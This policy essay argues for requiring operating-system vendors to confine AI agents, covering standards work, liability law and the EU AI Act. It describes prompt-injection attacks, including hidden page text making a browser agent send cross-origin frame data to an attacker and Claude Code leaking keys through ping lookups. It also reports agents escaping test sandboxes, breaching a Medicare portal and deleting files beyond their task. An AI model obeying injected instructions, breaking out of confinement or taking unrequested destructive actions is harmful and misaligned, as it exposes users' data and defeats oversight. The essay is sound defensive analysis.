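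Browser makers had a common rule for programs in pages but none for agents when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with agents in early 2026. ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode, Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet read embedded frames from other origins. Microsoft's Copilot in Edge did not read any frames, but it freely read other tabs, including those from different sites. Firefox gave its agent only the outer page's text, and only when the user pressed a button.

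In the attack that worked on Atlas, the user asks for a summary of a page that contains a frame from another site. The agent follows hidden instructions on the page to include the frame's contents in the summary and type it into a form, which then submits itself to the attacker. The agent has thus moved data between sites that the page's own program could never have read.

Many sensitive sites refuse to appear inside other sites' pages, which limits this version. But the attack also worked in reverse, with an embedded frame, such as an advertisement, stealing from the page around it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found the access such an attack needs in Chrome, Claude and Comet, but they did not find a working injection. They advise people to avoid these browsers for now.

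Google had published a design for this problem a few weeks earlier. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), each task gets two lists of origins, those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. If the accountant asks the agent to copy invoice totals from a webmail site into an online bookkeeping service, the mail site belongs on the first list and the bookkeeping service on the second. Chrome would not send the model anything from bank.com, which is on neither list. This is a confinement policy for a single task, defined by sites instead of files.

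The browser enforces the lists, but a model may have to decide what belongs on them. When the agent tries to visit a new site, a second model, which does not see the untrusted page content, judges whether the site is relevant. Another such check compares each action with the user's goal. Chrome also asks the user before purchases and visits to banking or medical sites. Google's first version was simpler than the design and tracked only the list of sites where the agent could both read and act. This may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner still found Gemini reading frames from other origins.

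Participants at a W3C session in November 2025 disagreed about how much such limits could prevent. According to the minutes, W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), one proposed a fixed "outer envelope", such as the set of sites an agent may act on, with less certain defences inside it. Another objected that no envelope would stop a shop from using hidden text to push the agent towards a slightly more expensive product. The first replied that an overpriced sweater is less frightening than a shop that can read your email. That seems right, and it is also the best argument for confining agents on a laptop.

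Participants in the session also ran into the Do Not Track problem. Some wanted sites to label text that agents should not trust, but one speaking for publishers pointed out that a publisher who disliked AI crawlers would label every article untrusted and every advertisement trusted.

### What the standards bodies are writing

The most prominent agent proposal at W3C is WebMCP, which Google and Microsoft employees edit. It lets a page offer functions such as "search products" or "add to cart", so that an agent doesn't have to work out which buttons to press. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* carries a notice that it is neither a W3C standard nor on track to become one. In February, Di Maio (2026) complained on a W3C mailing list that its security section was empty while Chrome already had an early preview. In Chromium's *Ready for Developer Testing* (2026), a Chrome engineer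 replied to similar worries that Chrome's version was a prototype for developers and that security work was under way.

W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) records an April discussion of a same-origin default for which frames may see a page's WebMCP functions. But WebMCP doesn't confine the agent that calls those functions. In August, Dominic Farolino of Google, one of WebMCP's main contacts, told W3C's architecture reviewers that no web interface could stop an agent from reading someone's email and typing personal details into the wrong site. Farolino argued that this protection has to come from a different layer. A reviewer answered that building agents into the web before solving the problem would make things worse. Both could be right, and if Farolino is, the browser and the operating system are the obvious places to put the boundary.

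The process has so far slowed WebMCP's approval but not its use. By August, developers had registered WebMCP functions about 172 million times in Chrome's public trial. W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the architecture group's public record of its review, shows that WebKit, Apple's browser engine project, opposed the proposal and that Mozilla was interested but wanted changes. Google's and Microsoft's browsers both use Chromium's engine, so their joint support does not amount to two independent implementations. The architecture group had not finished its review by October 26. It plans a separate document on the security, privacy and delegation problems of browsing agents, which could address confinement more directly than WebMCP does.

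Most of the other work concerns how agents communicate and identify themselves. New W3C community groups cover agent communication and arbitration, and agents' memory and declarations, though anyone with a few supporters can start such a group. In 2025 the IETF set up a group to let automated visitors prove to a website who runs them. Another IETF group is designing a way for sites to state whether AI developers may use their content. This resembles Do Not Track, except that sites state the preference instead of receiving it. A developer who posts as nich lists further identity work at the OpenID Foundation and NIST, the US standards agency.

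Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a common way for agents to connect to tools and data. The Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts, took over MCP in December 2025 (W3C, 2025). The foundation also received goose, an open-source agent, and AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. MCP has had a feature that lets an agent program specify which folders a tool should stay in. MCP's documentation describes this feature as coordination, not a security boundary, and leaves enforcement to the operating system.

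None of these projects specifies an enforced boundary around an agent on a person's computer. The cross-platform policy format of Microsoft's MXC comes closest.

The format still falls well short of a standard by the web's criteria. Microsoft controls it, MXC is its only substantial implementation, and it has no shared public test. OpenShell has its own policy format, so the industry may end up with two formats.

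MCP is a precedent for moving beyond this stage. Rivals adopted it while Anthropic still controlled it, and a neutral foundation took it over about a year after its release. Microsoft could hand over the policy format in the same way. A shared test suite would then matter at least as much as the format, because it would show publicly that MXC rejects address lists on a Mac, and Apple's customers could ask about that result.

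## The argument for placing the duty on operating system vendors

If customers and competitors don't give operating system vendors enough reason to agree on a boundary for agents, a legislature could require them to provide one. Nobody seems to have proposed such a statute, at least in the United States, although members of Congress produced several bills on agents in 2026.

The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards for organisations that deploy agents, including standards for tamper-proof logs (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would create a federal register of trusted agents and, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, require agents to act like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first. A third bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order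 a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, 2026, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*). Senate negotiators also want a duty of care for AI firms (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). All of these proposals target companies that develop, sell or deploy AI. The closest proposal to a vendor duty may be in a blog post by Srinivasan (2026), a law graduate, who wants policymakers to require infrastructure for tracing harm through chains of agents, which would help a court after an accident but would not confine the agents.

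The case for a vendor duty therefore has to combine the views of people who each accept part of it, some of whom would reject the conclusion. The case has five premises.

1. Something other than the agent has to enforce the boundary.
2. The operating system is the lowest layer through which all agents on a device pass, including those built on models whose developers no regulator can reach.
3. A few vendors can build the boundary more cheaply than many agent makers.
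4. Vendors will not supply enough of it unprompted, because other people bear much of the harm.
5. An obligation would improve on what the market now delivers.

### Premise 1: something other than the agent has to enforce the boundary

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several American universities, argues that engineers should treat the model inside an agent as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program. It examines eleven attacks on real products. In one, Claude Code followed a hidden instruction in a code file to read secret keys and then run ping, a command that checks whether another computer is reachable. The agent put the secrets into the name of the computer to be contacted, so they leaked when the machine looked up that name. Claude Code asked for approval before many commands that could send data out, but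 its developers had listed ping as safe. A filter outside the agent that allowed look-ups of only a few approved names would have blocked the leak, whichever command the agent had used.

Engineers who run agents have reached the same view. After a year of running Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which looks after companies' cloud systems, Mehta and Agarwal (2026) assume in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing and that it can bypass any control within its reach. The agent's own code may also be hostile. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an experiment that showed how easily an attacker could spread a malicious add-on through ClawHub, the public collection of skills for OpenClaw.

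A sceptic can reply that the effort belongs in the model. A model that reliably ignored hidden instructions would refuse to email the client list to a stranger, whereas a boundary that permits email would let the message through. Most researchers on agent security work on making models more robust. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that attackers have kept beating these defences without much extra effort, as they did earlier with defences for image-recognition models. The paper also makes the stronger claim that persistent attackers will always get past model-based defences. That claim is a conjecture, and better models could refute it, but the premise doesn't depend on it because a boundary is worth having as long as models sometimes fail.

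But the premise doesn't establish who should build the boundary. The agent's maker, an employer or another company can put one around the agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes a tool, NemoClaw, that starts the whole agent inside a sandbox.

### Premise 2: the operating system is the lowest common layer

Suppose the accountant stops paying for Claude and connects OpenClaw to an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Its developer is abroad, and a stranger has altered the model to weaken its safety training. No regulator can recall the copies, and no company monitors their use. But the agent still needs Windows to open a file. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of many agents, states the general rule that a lower layer that the agent cannot bypass must eventually control the agent's important actions.

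Programmers who use agents often trace the problem to the design of desktop systems. Alpert (2025) complains in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop* that these systems are not really designed for strong boundaries between the programs running on them. Alderson, in *Why sandboxing coding agents is harder than you think*, wants developers to rethink desktop systems the way Apple and Google rethought permissions for iOS and Android. Willison (2026) has built sandboxes partly so people can try models on their own machines without worrying about damage.

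The premise covers only agents that run on the device, and many don't. In Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents, for example, the agent works on a rented computer in one of Microsoft's data centres. If the accountant gives such an agent the password to the mailbox, the laptop plays no part in what happens next. The rented computer has an operating system too, but whoever runs the service already controls it and can confine the agent there. A duty concerning laptops will therefore achieve less as more work moves to rented machines.

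The point about open-weight models also needs narrowing. A vendor duty would protect an accountant who downloads an altered model in good faith. It would do little about the person who altered it or anyone else who wants to misuse one, because they can install a version of Linux with the confinement removed. A regulator may find the volunteers behind a small Linux distribution as hard to reach as the model's developer.

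Another difficulty is that vendors now build agents into the operating system itself. Meredith Whittaker, who heads the messaging service Signal, accuses them of "hollowing out" Signal's ability to guarantee privacy, according to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*. Encryption protects a message on its way to the phone, but not from an agent with system-level rights that reads it on arrival. A boundary that exempted the vendor's own agents would leave out some of the most powerful ones on the machine. The remedy is to apply the same rules to them. Microsoft has shown that a vendor can do this by designing its first agent workspace for an agent of its own.

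### Premise 3: a few vendors can build it more cheaply

Much of the support for this premise comes from developers who are tired of building sandboxes. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Codex uses a different combination of controls on each operating system. Code of Honor's *Sandboxing all the way down* describes a tool that runs agents on a Mac under a separate, limited account. macOS ties windows to the logged-in user, so an agent in the limited account can't open Apple's iPhone simulator to test an app. The tool's developer had to build a network bridge to a simulator running outside the sandbox. On Hacker News, Willison, posting as simonw, asked for "an easy, documented, supported way to run a binary" with limits on its files, memory and network, and was surprised at how hard this is.

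Legal scholars have a method for deciding whether such duplication justifies a duty. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. It follows that the law should often place the cost of an accident on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost, even if somebody else behaved worse. If a factory can fit a guard to a saw for a few dollars, and every buyer would need a day's training to be equally safe, the factory should pay for injuries, including those of careless buyers.

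A second rule tests whether a precaution is worth taking at all. The American judge Learned Hand stated it in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. A party should take care if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss if it happens. A precaution that costs $50 is worth taking against a 1 in 100 chance of losing $10,000, because P × L is $100. This assumes that the precaution always works. If it prevents only some accidents, the right comparison is with the amount by which it reduces P × L.

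In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, ten million people run agents on their laptops. Each has a 1 in 500 chance per year of an accident that costs $10,000 on average, so the expected annual loss is $20 per person, or $200 million in total. A good confinement boundary would prevent 60% of this loss, or $120 million a year.

There are 300 agent makers and five operating system vendors. Each agent maker could build and maintain its own boundary for $300,000 a year, or each vendor could supply one for $12 million a year and each agent maker would then spend $50,000 a year adapting its product. In the last column of the table, only the cost of adapting changes, from $50,000 to $150,000.

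| Yearly cost | Agent makers build it | Vendors build it | Vendors build it, and adapting costs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and upkeep | 300 × $300,000 = $90 million | 5 × $12 million = $60 million | 5 × $12 million = $60 million |
| Adapting agents | None | 300 × $50,000 = $15 million | 300 × $150,000 = $45 million |
| Total burden (B) | $90 million | $75 million | $105 million |
| Expected loss prevented | $120 million | $120 million | $120 million |

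All three arrangements pass Hand's test because the burden of each is below $120 million. If adaptation is cheap, the vendors' boundary costs $15 million less than 300 separate ones, so the duty is better placed on the vendors. If adaptation is expensive, the vendors' boundary costs $15 million more, and the agent makers should do the work themselves. The two approaches cost the same when adapting costs $100,000.

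Nobody has published real figures for these costs. The cost of adapting software deserves the most attention, because the makers of professional Mac software left Apple's store when its sandbox required too many changes. The share of losses prevented also matters. A boundary that stopped only 30% of the original loss would save $60 million, which is too little to justify either group building it.

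Several legal scholars place the burden on parties other than operating system vendors. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) considers developers the least cost avoiders, because they choose the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread the cost through their prices. *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (Logue) places the burden for physical injuries on the manufacturers and deployers of AI systems. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that when a securities firm uses a general AI model and breaks securities law, the firm could have prevented the violation more cheaply than the model's developer.

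These answers are compatible, because the cheapest avoider depends on the kind of accident. A brokerage with a compliance department is well placed to catch an illegal trade, where Windows would be no help. But limiting which files an agent can reach is probably cheaper than training a model never to delete photographs it had no reason to open. Logue's phrase is "cheapest deterrable cost avoider", and "deterrable" matters here because a rule has no effect on a developer who can ignore it. The foreign developer of an open-weight model might be able to prevent some harm cheaply but still be out of the rule's reach. Microsoft, Apple and Google would respond to a rule because they have offices, revenue and customers in every large market.

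### Premise 4: vendors will not supply enough unprompted

Suppose the five vendors in the invented example would together gain $40 million a year from a boundary, through extra sales and fewer support calls. Building it would cost them $60 million, so they wouldn't do it, even though it would prevent $120 million in losses. Most of the benefit would go to users and to people like the accountant's clients, who never chose the software. Economists call such effects on others externalities.

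*Economics*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, attributes many security failures to the fact that the people who guard a system are not the ones who suffer when it fails. It also explains why platforms often start out insecure. A vendor competing for dominance has to attract software developers as well as users, and security gets in developers' way. It is more profitable to let every application run with full rights until the vendor dominates the market, and to add security later, preferably in a form that ties customers to the product. Microsoft's early systems fit this account. DOS had no protection, and in the early 2000s Bill Gates finally halted development until the engineers had taken a course in secure coding. Even then, some of the new protection served other companies. Anderson cites a finding that much more effort went into protecting premium video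 in Windows than into protecting users' credit card numbers.

*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) models the problem mathematically. Several parties can each make an effort to keep a system working. One unit of effort costs party *i* an amount *c<sub>i</sub>*, a working system is worth *v<sub>i</sub>* to that party, and P is the probability that the system works.

In the total-effort case, P depends on the sum of everybody's efforts. Each party is willing to add effort until *v<sub>i</sub>* × P′ = *c<sub>i</sub>*, where P′ is the increase in P from one more unit of effort. The party with the highest ratio of value to cost therefore makes all the effort, and the others free ride. But society would benefit from more effort, until the sum of everybody's values times P′ equals the lowest cost. If a working boundary is worth 1 to the vendor and 3 to everyone else, the vendor stops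 when another dollar of effort would still bring society four dollars' worth of protection. A fine equal to the harm others suffer would correct this, if it falls on the party with the lowest cost of effort.

In the weakest-link case, P depends on the smallest effort, as when several families each maintain a section of a flood wall. No family gains by building higher than the lowest section, so the party with the lowest ratio of value to cost sets the level for all.

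Agent confinement mixes the two cases. If Windows limited every program's access to the photographs folder, the limit would hold however careless OpenClaw's developers were. But a Microsoft Execution Container protects the accountant only if Microsoft keeps the container secure and OpenClaw's developers write a strict policy for it, so the protection depends on whichever of them is less careful. This weakens the case for holding only the cheapest avoider liable. Varian notes that the doctrine is correct only in rather special circumstances, of which total effort is one. With a weakest link, the law has to set a level of due care and make whoever falls below it pay. For containers, the law would therefore have to set requirements for agent makers as well as operating system vendors.

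Microsoft's behaviour contradicts a strong version of this premise. Nobody obliged the company to build MXC. The preview came out seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the summer's incidents can't have prompted it. According to Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents*, the collaboration with OpenClaw began informally, when that agent's creator approached Microsoft. Microsoft had a commercial incentive, because companies that fear agents won't put them on their staff's computers. Nvidia, which sells the chips that agents run on, had the same incentive. Millward reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called running agents without MXC a "nonstarter" at Microsoft's October event. Microsoft also moved faster than the history of Windows would have suggested, offering confinement while the market for personal agents was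 still forming.

The weaker claim that vendors supply less confinement than society needs is easier to defend. Microsoft has done most for customers who pay for security. An administrator can require containers through Intune and track agents' identities through Entra, both Microsoft business services, but the accountant gets whatever boundary OpenClaw's developers request. Anderson's account predicts that a platform trying to attract agent makers would make confinement optional in this way. Microsoft says that Defender, the antivirus program in Windows, gives all customers, including home users, some protection against prompt injection. Apple has had the same incentives but has built nothing specifically for confining agents on the Mac. Microsoft's example therefore shows that a vendor may act voluntarily, but not that vendors in general will.

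The law adds little pressure. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, attempts in the United States to make software developers generally liable for harm have mostly faltered, though ordinary negligence law still applies in principle. The European Union has gone further.

### Premise 5: an obligation would improve on the market

A law could freeze a design before anyone knows whether it is the right one. In July 2026, Scott Logic's *Choosing the right tool safety approach for coding agents* still described support for process sandboxing on Windows as immature. A law passed that month that specified the best available technology would have mandated a preview that Microsoft itself warned against treating as a security boundary. By October the technology had changed, and small virtual machines may change it again. Sabin reports that in September American officials took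 a similar line on AI rules in general, urging other G20 members to take a hands-off approach.

Some of the immaturity will take more than another release to fix, because nobody has a reliable way to turn each new request into a precise policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for formal proof that such a policy enforces the user's intent, and treats this as an open research problem. *AgentKernel* (2026) argues that checks on a program's requests to the kernel can't detect prompt injection, and proposes a new layer of software with services that take account of an agent's intent and where its memories came from.

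But supporters of new layers still rely on the operating system. *AgentKernel* describes enforcement by the operating system as the "ultimate backstop", and *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* gives it much the same role. Engineers have been building limits on files and network connections for decades, and phones enforce file limits on billions of devices, so these limits are mature enough to require, while methods for translating requests into policies are not. A law could require the limits and leave the policies to competition, much as browser makers fixed what one site may read from another but kept changing the implementation. Such a law would still carry some risk, since even a simple requirement can remain in force after the reason for it is gone.

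The other danger is false reassurance. If Windows displayed the word "confined" beside OpenClaw, the accountant might trust it with the password to the bookkeeping service. The worry is realistic, because most of the software practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed were more willing to grant an agent's requests in an isolated environment. But confinement leaves many risks uncovered. Li and colleagues divide an agent into subsystems, like those of an operating system, and find that most current defences protect only two of them, isolation and the supply of add-ons. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks. The agent had more privilege than it needed in six of them, but information went somewhere it shouldn't have in all eleven. Limits on access can prevent some of those leaks, but they don't control what an agent does with data it is allowed to have.

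Vendors could reduce this danger by making narrower promises. A vendor could say "this agent can open only the Invoices folder", which the accountant can understand and a tester can check, unlike "this agent is safe". The law would also have to keep agent makers responsible for the harms that a boundary can't stop, or those makers might treat the vendor's compliance as their own.

Liability is the main alternative to an obligation for anyone who accepts that the market falls short. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) presents it as a direct financial incentive to find and fix risks before release. Liability also leaves the design to the companies, so it can't lock in a particular one. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, defends, with qualifications, applying negligence law to developers of large AI models, and expects tort law to be the main form of governance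 until there is stronger regulation. The News International's *OpenAI calls for binding national AI safety framework* (2026) reports that OpenAI has urged Congress to pass such regulation, with mandatory rules based on what models can do. These rules would apply to model developers such as OpenAI itself.

Liability works poorly when the victim can't prove what went wrong. Herbosch, who generally favours existing law, concedes that AI's complexity makes both negligence and causation hard to prove. Suppose the accountant's client list leaks. The cause might be Claude's training, OpenClaw's policy, a flaw in Windows or the accountant's own settings, and a small firm could hardly afford experts to find out which. The European Union considered a rule that would have presumed causation once a victim showed harm and fault, but did not adopt it. A published requirement for confinement would make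 such cases easier, because a court could compare what the vendor supplied with what it should have supplied. It would also set the level of due care needed to address Varian's weakest-link problem. Liability and a confinement requirement therefore work better together than separately.

How much an obligation would add depends on the system. On phones, a duty to provide basic confinement would change almost nothing. On Windows, it would do little for companies, but it could ensure that the Home edition has the feature and stop Microsoft from quietly withdrawing it. It would add most on the Mac. Users whose agent makers ignore the feature would gain nothing unless the law also required confinement by default. There is a stronger case that such a requirement would improve on what the market provides, but it would depend on recognising agents, which is difficult.

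## What model developers, agent makers and deployers would still answer for

A law that made Microsoft confine agents would not release Anthropic, OpenClaw's developers or the accountant from their existing duties, because those duties follow from what each of them does, such as training a model, selling a program or holding clients' data. But those duties only partly cover containment, and some parties might take less care once Microsoft had to confine agents.

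### What the law asks of each party

The European Union's AI Act has regulated developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, since August 2025. Nemko, a testing and certification company, lists their duties. Every developer must keep technical documentation. Those whose models pose systemic risks (roughly, harm on the scale of a whole society) must also assess and reduce those risks, evaluate their models, report serious incidents and secure the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't specify how to contain a model.

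OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary code of practice that adds some detail. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that signatories agree to assess systemic risks over a model's entire life, including before release, and to continue developing or using it only if they find the risks acceptable. The code also lists sandboxes as a way to stop a model from copying itself out of the company's systems. This is about as close as European AI law comes to a confinement rule, but it protects the company's model rather than protecting the accountant from the agent.

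California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models, which the AI Act never explicitly mentions. But SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers generally have to report losing control of a model only if somebody is hurt. The escapes in the summer of 2026 were far below these thresholds.

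New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Neither state requires confinement for an agent running on a customer's computer.

Agent makers have lighter duties. The AI Act requires little of OpenClaw's developers beyond telling people that they are dealing with an AI, unless they offer OpenClaw for a purpose the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. If they suspect that a model developer is breaking the rules that apply to it, they can report it to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, through a channel described in the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

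Deployers of high-risk systems will have to follow the maker's instructions, have competent people oversee the system and keep its logs. The Act's first major amendment, in force since last summer according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026), postponed most of these duties until December 2027. Sorting invoices isn't a high-risk use anyway, so the accountant faces more legal risk from the older EU data protection rules, which require anyone who holds clients' personal data for business to keep it secure. An accountant who had given an agent access to the whole disk would struggle to defend that choice after a leak.

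### The Commission's planned investigations

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for model developers on August 2, 2026, within days of the first disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already briefed it. Officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, Foo (2026) reports for Reuters. By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to MLex (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes requests that asked the developers of the most advanced models, among other things, whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient.

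On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says these could open in December or slip to January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but the procedure takes time. The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, an EU regulation that the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, gives the company access to the file and a chance to answer preliminary findings.

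The companies' best defence is probably the Act's exemption for research, testing or development that takes place before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased and being tested, so the exemption seems to fit them well. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and nobody had planned for the models to reach Hugging Face.

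Pistillo, writing before the incidents, offers the Commission a way around this defence. A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU. If the system contains the company's own model, then under one of the Act's recitals (explanatory paragraphs) the model counts as on the market. On this reading, a model that a company's staff in Europe already use for daily work has lost the exemption, even if no customer has access to it.

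A separate exemption covers models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law, which exempts research only when it uses small quantities under controlled conditions. On that reading, the exemption would probably not cover an experiment that ends up inside another company's servers.

The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would judge each incident separately. If so, the Medicare breach looks like a better case for the Commission than the Hugging Face one, because the agent in the Medicare breach was researching health spending rather than taking a test. But the Commission would also have to connect the breach to the EU, and it involved an American company's agent on an Australian website. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament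 who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case judgement doesn't give enough legal certainty. He wants the Act updated if the exemption turns out to cover escapes.

### The known incidents under a vendor duty

The following table asks what would probably have happened in the best-known incidents if operating system vendors had already had a duty.

| Incident | Where the agent ran | Who set the boundary | Likely effect of a vendor duty |
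|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models enter Hugging Face | OpenAI's test environment | OpenAI | None, because OpenAI already had a boundary and the models found a way through it |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations | A test environment | Anthropic and whoever ran its tests | Little, because the testers controlled the settings |
| Gemini enters three companies | A test environment run by Irregular | Irregular and Google | Some under a duty to default, if the network had stayed off until somebody opened it |
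| An OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal | OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI | None, because a research agent needs access to public websites |
| OpenClaw removes a stranger from a gym's waiting list | The user's own installation | The user | None, because the agent had to reach the gym's site |
| Claude Code allegedly deletes 48,000 files | A developer's machine | The developer, through Claude Code's settings | Possibly large under a duty to default; smaller under a duty to provide, since Claude Code already offers a sandbox on some systems |

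AI laboratories already set the boundaries for their own tests, so requiring operating system vendors to provide confinement would add little for them. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's models reached the internet during a test through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. That requirement would not have fixed the flaw, and OpenAI would still have had to decide which outside connections its test needed.

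A vendor's default could change the outcome on a laptop, where an agent often has no boundary at all, but a laboratory's engineers would replace it with their own settings. The table probably understates the benefit on laptops because most of its entries come from developers' disclosures, and a laptop owner who loses a folder rarely makes the news. Limits on writing and deleting are most useful against accidents of that kind. The laboratory escapes are a better argument for stricter rules on model developers than for a duty on Microsoft or Apple.

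### The revised Product Liability Directive

The AI Act lets the Commission fine companies but doesn't compensate people whose files an agent has destroyed. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not at fault. It counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. Its recitals (also in the pre-signature text, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024)) give operating systems and AI systems as examples. The recitals also include software that runs in the cloud, so the directive can apply to a model developer as well as the maker of a program on a laptop.

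Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. A victim therefore couldn't claim from volunteers who give away an agent or a Linux distribution. But a company that builds the free code into a product it sells answers for defects in that code. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company also answers for an agent it sells under its own brand.

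A directive takes effect through national laws, and these are late. By August 2026 several countries had published bills, but *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, since updated) lists only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted theirs. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on December 4, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). An Austrian whose agent causes damage this month may have to rely on the old rules.

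A person can claim under the directive only for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damaged property, and for destroyed or corrupted data. The recitals exclude data used for professional purposes, even partly. Privacy breaches and purely financial losses don't give rise to a claim by themselves. If an agent leaked the accountant's client list, the clients would have to use data protection law. If it paid a false invoice, the directive wouldn't cover the loss. ActuIA reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses from their AI agents, and the directive doesn't prevent this.

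### A claim over deleted records

Suppose the accountant buys a commercial agent that runs confined on Windows, and gives it permission to read and write in a folder of clients' records. The accountant asks it to remove duplicates. The agent deletes everything belonging to a client called Lee, including tax papers and scans of family documents. Windows allows this because permission to write includes permission to delete.

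Lee's claim against the agent's maker probably fails because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, and the accountant was using the records for work. The directive doesn't state whose purposes count, so Lee could argue that the family documents were private. But the exclusion is meant to limit the number of lawsuits, and a court would probably apply it. Lee would then have to sue the accountant for negligence or breach of contract, and the accountant could try to recover the money from the agent's maker under ordinary contract law.

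Now suppose Lee was the agent maker's customer, ran the agent at home and gave it access to a folder of purely private records. The directive would cover the loss of those records, including the cost of restoring them. If Lee could restore them from a backup for free, Lee might have no financial loss to claim for.

Lee would have to show that the agent was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. An agent that deletes originals when its user asks it to remove duplicates probably fails that test. Its maker couldn't avoid liability by saying that AI is unpredictable, because a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour stays liable for the harm. Lee wouldn't have to explain how the model works. If Lee's claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as its logs. If it is still excessively difficult to prove that the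 agent was defective or that the defect caused the loss, Lee need only show that this is likely. The court must then presume it, though the maker can try to rebut the presumption.

If the agent's maker had built Claude into the agent, Lee could also claim from Anthropic by arguing that the model was a defective component. Anthropic could avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the agent's design, for instance because the agent never checked that two files were identical before deleting one. If Lee had chosen the model, the agent's maker would still be responsible for its own program, but it could argue that it had only made the connection possible, which isn't enough under the directive to make it responsible for the model.

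Microsoft would have a good defence, because its confinement kept the agent inside one folder, as promised. A vendor doesn't become responsible for another company's agent merely by letting it run. Lee could argue that confinement, like a smoke alarm, exists to prevent damage and had failed to do so. Microsoft would answer that it had done what it promised. That answer would be weaker if Microsoft had labelled the agent "safe" in Windows, since courts consider how a manufacturer presents a product.

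The permission Lee gave would probably not defeat the claim. A court may reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, but giving an agent access to a folder it has to tidy is ordinary use. Under the directive, manufacturers should also allow for foreseeable lapses of attention, and experiments on approval fatigue have made hasty approvals very foreseeable.

A vendor duty could let Lee hold Microsoft liable as well as the agent's maker. Suppose a law required Windows to let users allow writing but not deletion, and Windows didn't offer this. If Lee showed that Windows broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of loss, the court would presume that Windows was defective. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on product security, might support a similar argument.

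### Would model developers take less care?

People tend to take less care when somebody else pays for their mistakes, which economists call moral hazard. If Microsoft had to compensate every victim of a badly behaved agent, Anthropic would have less reason to spend money on making Claude resist hidden instructions. That would matter because confinement can't stop a hijacked agent from misusing the access it needs for its task.

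Under the Product Liability Directive, when several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then seek a share from the others, a right called recourse. None of them can use a contract to escape its liability to the victim. So even if Microsoft could prevent harm from file access at the lowest cost, Anthropic would still be liable for a defective model.

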